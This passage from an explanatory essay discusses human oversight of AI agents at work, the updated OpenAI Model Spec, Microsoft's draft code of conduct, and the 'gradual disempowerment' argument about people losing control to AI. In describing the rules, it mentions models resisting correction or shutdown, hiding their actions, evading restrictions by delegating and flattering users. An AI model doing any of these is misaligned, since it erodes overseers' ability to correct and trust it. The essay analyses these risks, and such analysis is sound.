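A clerk who spends twenty seconds on each draft can approve 180 an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, the limit is 30, and the company needs six times as many clerks. Few companies would pay for that. They could instead check a random sample properly, but the sample has to be large. If a share $p$ of replies is faulty, a sample of $n$ contains at least one faulty reply with probability

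$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When 1.5% of replies are faulty, a sample of 20 has only a 26% chance of containing a faulty one, while a sample of 200 has a 95% chance. The company can also slip known mistakes into the drafts to see how many its reviewers catch, much as airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays. Anthropic's studies showed how far checking can fall behind agents' output, but they didn't test whether limiting each reviewer's load would help. A limit also wouldn't help reviewers catch mistakes they had learned from the agent, however few drafts they had to check.

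Working without the agent keeps people's skills in use and reveals when those skills have faded, which people may not notice on their own. *Agentic Evolution* calls for monitoring and maintaining the abilities of both people and agents for as long as a system is in use. The loss of output from working without the agent can be small. If a clerk answers ten requests an hour with the agent and six without it, working without it one day in ten reduces output by 4%.

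The evidence is better for learners than for experts. The trials with programmers and students suggest that people should do the thinking themselves while they learn a skill. The Polish endoscopy centres already worked without the software on some days, and detection on those days still fell. If the software caused the decline, working without it on some days was not enough to prevent that. The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors may not need such days. A company could first use days without the agent as a test, and pay for more practice only if the test shows a decline.

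People outside the workflow can judge a team's aim by a standard that the agent hasn't influenced. A company could write down its support team's aim before the agent arrives, then ask someone from another department to compare it with fifty recent cases each quarter. This reviewer may not know why the aim changed and may mistake a sensible change for drift, so they should ask the team to justify the new aim before deciding whether to restore the old one.

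One simulation suggests that review procedures may not be enough. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that hand more and more decisions to very advanced AI. Without safeguards, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Adding procedures for contesting decisions and guaranteed attention to important problems delayed this until 25 to 35 years but didn't prevent it. Sahoo argues that such procedures rely on skilled people, who become scarcer as the process continues. He therefore proposes protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring people to deliberate on some decisions themselves, even though this is slower.

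The numbers depend on equations and settings that Sahoo chose, so they aren't a forecast. The point about skill still applies to an office, because a reviewer who learned the job from the same agent isn't really an outsider.

Inspectable memory lets people find and delete a bad rule, as long as the rule is stored as text and not in the model's weights. This is a reason to keep what an agent learns in text for as long as possible, even if tuning would work better. Being able to read a rule isn't enough to judge it, though, and most of the instructions in Zarzycki's survey came without a reason. A company could give every rule a reason and an expiry date, at the risk of losing useful rules that nobody remembers to renew. The survey did not test a remedy like this.

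In a staged deployment, one team gets a new version first, and the others wait until its effects are clear. Two weeks may be enough to expose a software fault, but not a loss of skill. Changes in people are also harder to reverse than changes in software. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but a company that stopped hiring juniors three years ago can't quickly replace the staff it would have trained. If a workplace has more than one stable state, undoing the latest change may not return it to the earlier state. A week-long holdout, in which the team works without the agent, would show whether it can still cope. This would annoy customers, but a company that couldn't risk it would learn that it depends heavily on the agent.

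Ordinary tests also miss how people respond to an agent. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a benchmark stays the same when a system improves, and they call for tests in which the other parties adapt. For the support agent, the company could pay twenty people to seek refunds they aren't owed and let them swap tactics for a month. These testers might be more determined than real customers, and they couldn't reproduce the effect on a clerk of approving drafts for a year. Simulated people would be cheaper, but they may all share the tendencies of the model that simulates them. The argument for these tests comes from game theory, not from comparisons between test results and later use.

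### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also write rules for how their models treat people. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

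*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages on how OpenAI wants to handle people who might later change their minds. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it and help them think it over. But it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This approach would have suited the people who regretted messages Claude had drafted, but it is less help to someone like Carroll and colleagues' Bob, whose considered opinion is itself the result of the system's influence.

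Under the Spec, models should also support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes much of this but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that limiting and reporting side effects is now a principle users can override, though this may change little in practice.

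The new guidance on context covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. In a slowly changing workplace, this could work against human agency, because the agent may already have influenced the people those records describe. If a team's messages since October are all about closing requests quickly, the model can reasonably infer that the team wants help with that. The Spec has a partial defence against flattery, since a model should not take a perspective merely because it thinks people want to hear it.

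Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, released on 14 September 2026, focuses on human control. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, hide their actions, or expand the goals that operators set. Any agents they delegate to must follow safety limits at least as strict as the models' own. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail at the task rather than work around the rules.

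Both documents describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Microsoft hadn't used its draft code in training at the time of publication. Microsoft plans to revise the code after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

A right to shut the agent down protects people only if they can tell when to use it. The support team's manager could have switched off the agent on any day of the year, but saw no reason to. Even if the agent had obeyed nearly every rule in both documents, the year would have gone much the same way, because the important decisions were people's to make. A well-designed agent might have reported that nobody had changed a draft for three weeks, but somebody would still have had to act on the report.

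Rules for one model also don't govern how models interact. Trivedi and colleagues note that a system can follow its specification and still make things worse when it interacts with other systems that adapt, as the pricing programs did. And a company that limits its reviewers' workload and schedules days without agents may lose customers to a rival that does neither.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

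This competitive pressure is central to an argument about whole societies. Most discussions of losing control of AI imagine a sudden takeover or deliberate misuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, even if no AI system seeks power. In outline:

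1. Economies, states and cultures serve people to a large extent because they need people's work and thinking.
2. Competition will lead them to replace people with AI until they hardly need people.
3. People will not recover the influence they lose in this way.
4. So people could permanently lose control over the systems that determine how they live.

Kulveit and colleagues present this as a serious risk rather than a certainty. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

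The economy most clearly illustrates the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because thousands of people, from farmers to baristas, found it worthwhile to supply one, and can afford it mainly because somebody pays for the customer's own work. People also steer the economy deliberately, through boycotts and strikes for example, but Kulveit and colleagues think this matters less than the economy's everyday dependence on people. They argue similarly that a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes.

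But societies look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, who are protected by laws, votes and decency. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners once worked, that they vote, and that the workers who pay for them expect to grow old. These societies still depend on human labour as a whole, so they don't show what would happen in one that didn't.

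Oil states are a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing much work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive with less dependence on workers' taxes, at least where the government still needs people for nearly everything else. The premise plausibly describes one important pressure on institutions, but it is too strong if it means that nothing else would sustain them.

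### How far and how fast AI replaces people

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why competition would favour AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight would be slower than rivals that don't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas an expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. When people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it and employers stop paying for the training, which makes the replacement more likely, a process the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment.

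The best-known contrary view comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades to arrive. They argue that better AI methods change the economy only after they have been turned into useful products and individuals and organisations have adopted them. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work inside them. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and the need for testing slow adoption further.

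Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can steer this process. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying, monitoring and controlling AI, and they argue that badly controlled systems will often make too many errors to be worth using. They want governments to build resilience rather than plan for one irreversible loss of control, so that societies can absorb failures and correct them.

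The essay treats what a model can do and how quickly organisations change as separate matters, so fast progress in AI models since its publication doesn't refute its point about adoption. Slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues either, because their argument needs replacement to continue but allows for it to take fifty years. Slowness gives people more time to respond, though it also makes each year's change easier to overlook. The more important disagreement is about whether people will keep the work of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into this work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work on a scale too large, fast and complex for people to oversee, and competitors to cut back whatever oversight remains.

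Economists also object that people can keep jobs even if AI is better at everything. Computing power is limited, so firms gain most by using AI where its advantage is largest and leaving other work to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If a firm can rent enough AI to do a clerk's work for £2 an hour, it has little reason to pay the clerk more than that, unless customers want to deal with a person. People might then still work but have much less economic influence.

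### Whether people could recover lost influence

Even if people lose influence for a time, they might notice and take it back. After the Industrial Revolution, workers in many countries won shorter hours, safer factories and the vote. Governments can tax AI companies, give citizens shares in them or reserve certain decisions for people.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that economies, states and cultures affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws then let them earn more. The earlier recoveries also relied on bargaining power that AI would weaken. Factory workers could strike because owners needed their labor, and governments needed workers' taxes and needed their sons as soldiers.

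This is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to win back influence after AI has replaced most of them. It is a weaker objection to acting early. While people still do most of the work, they can strike, vote and buy from someone else, so the premise holds only if they do too little for many years. That could happen, particularly if incomes are rising and nobody feels poorer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome like this, in which people stay comfortable but the economy increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. But they identify obstacles to a response and don't show that it would fail.

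If AI systems obey their owners, power could pass to a small group of rich shareholders and officials instead of to machines. That would be bad for everyone else, and it calls for different remedies, such as competition law and wider ownership. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is a risk, but think people may also hand much of the power to AI systems.

### Which workplace findings bear on the dispute

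Evidence from offices is mainly about whether competition replaces people. Young people's employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, and junior hires make up a smaller share of hiring at Anthropic. Anticipatory disinvestment would look like this early on, but both changes could also have other causes. A shortage of human attention, as at Anthropic, also gives companies a reason to remove checks. However, most US businesses still didn't use AI in late 2026, and office workers in the randomised Copilot trial changed little except how much time they spent on email. Both results fit the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although the trial used tools from 2023 and 2024.

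The growth of meta-work at Anthropic partly supports each view. Staff moved into directing and checking agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but couldn't keep up with the agents' output.

None of these studies tests whether institutions stop serving people when those institutions no longer need them. A company that hires fewer juniors still needs customers who earn wages, and none of the office studies measures how a government treats its voters. The studies of skill loss are only indirectly relevant to whether people could recover their influence, since a doctor who has become worse at finding polyps can still vote, strike and lobby for a law. A long fall in labour's share of national income would be more relevant, especially if governments came to depend on AI companies for revenue and then became less responsive to what their citizens wanted.
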